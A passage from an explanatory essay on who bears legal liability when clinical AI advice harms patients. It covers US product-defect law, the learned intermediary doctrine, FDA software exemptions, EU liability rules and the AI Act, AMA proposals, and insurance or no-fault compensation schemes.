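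The husband may be able to prove a defect without explaining the system's reasoning. If his wife had kidney failure, he can argue that the developer sold the system for all patients without telling hospitals how badly it performs for some of them. A safer design would have blocked the same system from advising on those patients. Test records could prove all of this. If her kidneys were healthy, however, the system was right about 94% of patients like her. Her death may then have resulted from an error within the 6% rate that the developer had openly reported, which is very hard to call a defect.

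### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

American law gives makers of drugs and medical devices a further defence. Makers normally have to warn the people who use their products, but under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug has to warn only the doctor, who knows the patient and can decide which risks matter for that patient. Courts developed the doctrine for drugs in the 1960s and later extended it to medical devices.

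If a court applied the doctrine to the system in the operation example, the developer would have to warn the surgeons that the system does badly with kidney failure, but would not have to warn the patient. If the surgeons ignored the warning, the husband could blame them, but not the developer, for the patient's not knowing about the problem. The doctrine does not protect a developer that failed to warn the doctors, and it does not defeat a claim that the design was defective. It would have done little to protect Cerner, because the surgeon said that nobody had warned her.

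The doctrine assumes that the doctor can act on the warning. A doctor who reads that a drug can damage the liver can order a liver test before prescribing it. If a developer warns only that its system "may sometimes be wrong", the doctor can't tell when to ignore the system's advice. Courts could reasonably find such a warning inadequate and require one that identifies the types of patients for whom the system performs badly.

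### What American regulators exempt

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that advises doctors is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
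3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals.
4. It lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The system in the operation example fails the first condition if it analyzes scans itself. Even if it uses only the radiologist's written reports, it fails the fourth, because the surgeons can't see what the advice is based on. Its developer must therefore comply with the FDA's device rules.

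In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption. It had previously treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It still expects doctors to be able to review the basis for the advice, so developers should describe the software's logic, data and test results in plain language. Software for urgent decisions still does not qualify, because doctors would not have time for this review.

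The exemption depends on whether doctors can see the reasons for the advice, not on whether they can check that it is right. The points table for surgical risk described earlier could qualify, although nobody can check its predictions beforehand. An opaque program that suggests a rare disease would not qualify, even if a blood test could show the same day whether the suggestion was right. The exemption therefore excludes many unverifiable recommendations, but only because they are also opaque.

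Regulation can also make it harder to sue. Once a device has passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, federal law blocks most state-law injury claims against its maker. Most medical AI has taken an easier route, in which the maker shows that the device is similar to one already on sale. Patients harmed by these devices are usually still free to sue. If regulators moved high-risk AI to the stricter review, patients would get better-tested systems but could lose their claims when those systems failed.

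Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and to add monitoring of products on the market only when their risks justify it.

### The European Union's rules

European law makes it easier to sue developers. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so claimants do not have to show that the maker was careless, but they must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

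The directive removes several of the obstacles in *Sampson* and *Lowe*. A developer can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured patient, and a doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. If a claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can then try to prove otherwise.

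These rules would help the husband a great deal if the wife had kidney failure, since he could obtain the test records and would not have to explain the network. They would help much less if her kidneys were healthy. Even under strict liability, a system is not defective merely because it was wrong about her, if its maker accurately described it as right nine times in ten.

Developers also keep a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. A hospital that substantially changes a system, perhaps by retraining it on its own patients' data, could count as the maker and so be liable under the directive too.

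The directive does not cover ordinary negligence by doctors and hospitals. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so patients who sue a hospital still depend on national rules.

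The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm by requiring makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and reject its output. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with the right training and authority. These rules don't require anyone to be able to verify each recommendation, so a hospital could follow the Act and still use the system in the operation example.

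As passed, the Act applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. The liability rules take effect before either date. Once the duties apply, patients will be able to cite a breach as evidence of a defect, because the directive lets courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered.

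### What American doctors are asking for

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for dividing liability that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA presented it as a call for "clear accountability". According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the association argues that doctors should not have to be responsible for preventing AI from harming patients when they have little control over how it is built and used.

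Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which make one party cover the other's legal losses. Suppose a court awards the husband $2 million and finds the developer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the husband still receives $2 million, but the hospital pays all of it and the developer pays nothing for having sold a badly tested system.

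Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals bargain for contracts that make developers pay for errors in a system's output and hospitals pay for errors in how they use it. Hospitals can insist on these terms because many developers are competing for their business. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* adds that buyers should ask developers to waive the disclaimers in their terms of use. A large hospital group may get such terms, but a small rural clinic probably has less bargaining power.

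In November, the AMA went further and called for new laws. Besides the legal protection for doctors described earlier, it wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. It also wants hospitals, insurers and anyone else who requires doctors to use a product to be responsible if that leads to harm. One of its examples is an AI system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, when the doctor may be unable to check what data it used.

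The AMA represents doctors, and its proposals unsurprisingly move liability away from them. Its principle is still fair, since the surgeons did not choose the training data and may not have chosen the system. But the same principle leaves doctors responsible for what they do control, including whether they examined the patient and looked at the data the hospital could show them.

The greater risk is that lawmakers adopt only part of the package. If a state protected surgeons but left the law on developers as it is, the husband could lose his claim against the surgeons and then be unable to prove a defect in the software. Nobody would pay him, and the developer would have no more reason to take care than before. A state that protects doctors should therefore make it easier to sue developers at the same time.

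Hospitals share some of the doctors' views. Bettelheim reports that they generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring how systems perform, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in a black box. Design flaws are hard for a hospital to find, but only the hospital sees what happens to its patients. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. *Lowe* fits his account of the courts better than *Sampson* does.

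### When no doctor is involved

Some AI systems make decisions without a doctor, which the AMA opposes. At its 2026 annual meeting, it adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. A resolution submitted to the AMA in March 2026 asked it to draft laws against using AI as a substitute for a doctor in prescribing or managing care, and against licensing AI "providers". The resolution cites an article about Doctronic, a company that had raised $20 million to offer patients an "AI doctor".

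The legal position is simpler when no doctor is involved, because the developer can't say that a doctor made the final decision, and there is no learned intermediary to warn. One example is the device mentioned earlier that screens for diabetic eye disease. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the device's errors and carries malpractice insurance, as a doctor would.

That device has an easier task than the system in the operation example. An eye specialist can examine anyone it flags, and the company can estimate from trials how many cases it will miss. A developer that had to insure every decision about surgery would need equally good estimates. Without them, an insurer might charge too much or refuse to cover it. The current rules give such a developer a reason to keep a doctor in the process even if she doesn't improve the decisions, because patients may sue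 her instead of the company.

### Ways of paying for the harm

Governments could use several methods to change who pays. Under full strict liability, the developer would pay for every death that its system's wrong advice caused, whether or not anyone could find a defect. Under compulsory insurance, the present rules on fault would stay, but every developer would need a policy large enough to pay a successful claim. Under a no-fault scheme, a fund would pay injured patients without anyone having to prove who was to blame.

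These options affect developers' behaviour differently. Suppose a developer could prevent ten deaths by spending $2 million on testing its system with kidney patients. Suppose also that compensation is $500,000 per death and that, under the present rules, only one family in five wins its case against the developer.

| Scheme | What skipping the test costs this developer | Does testing save it money? | How soon families receive money |
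|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | $1 million | No | Often after years, if they win |
| Present rules with compulsory insurance | Up to $1 million, through higher premiums | No, unless the insurer insists on the test | Often after years, but the money is there |
| Full strict liability | $5 million | Yes | Sooner, though they may still dispute the cause |
| No-fault fund, with costs shared equally by 50 developers | $100,000 | No | Usually within months |
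| No-fault fund that charges each developer for its own errors | $5 million | Yes | Usually within months |

The court cases show how slow the present system can be. Sampson died in October 2015, and his widow's claims were still undecided in May 2023. Taylor was injured in April 2016, and an appeals court did not decide until November 2022 that a jury should hear the case against Cerner.

Compulsory insurance makes sure that a family who wins a lawsuit gets paid, even if the start-up they sued owes them $2 million and has almost nothing in the bank. It improves safety only if insurers charge more for badly tested systems, and they need the developers' test results to do that.

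Full strict liability gives the developer the strongest reason to test, but it could discourage hospitals from using a better system. In the operation example, the developer would pay for the harm from all ten of the system's errors per hundred patients and would raise its price to cover them. The surgeons pay only for errors that involve negligence, which may be one or two of their twenty. A hospital that considered only cost might then choose the surgeons, even though they make twice as many errors. Wilkinson's warning in *Lowe* is more persuasive here than it was about a misleading screen.

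A no-fault scheme avoids this if it treats human and machine mistakes the same way. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries without proof of fault since 1974, and in return they generally can't sue for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance pays for injuries that an experienced specialist would have avoided. The husband might have a good claim under the Swedish test, because his wife's surgeons had wanted to operate.

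Such schemes usually pay less than a successful lawsuit would, and patients still have to show that the treatment, or the lack of it, caused the injury. If taxes or flat levies provide the money, developers and hospitals save little by being careful. To give them more reason to be careful, a government could have the fund pay the husband without waiting for an investigation, then recover the money from the developer or the hospital if the investigation found a defect or negligence.
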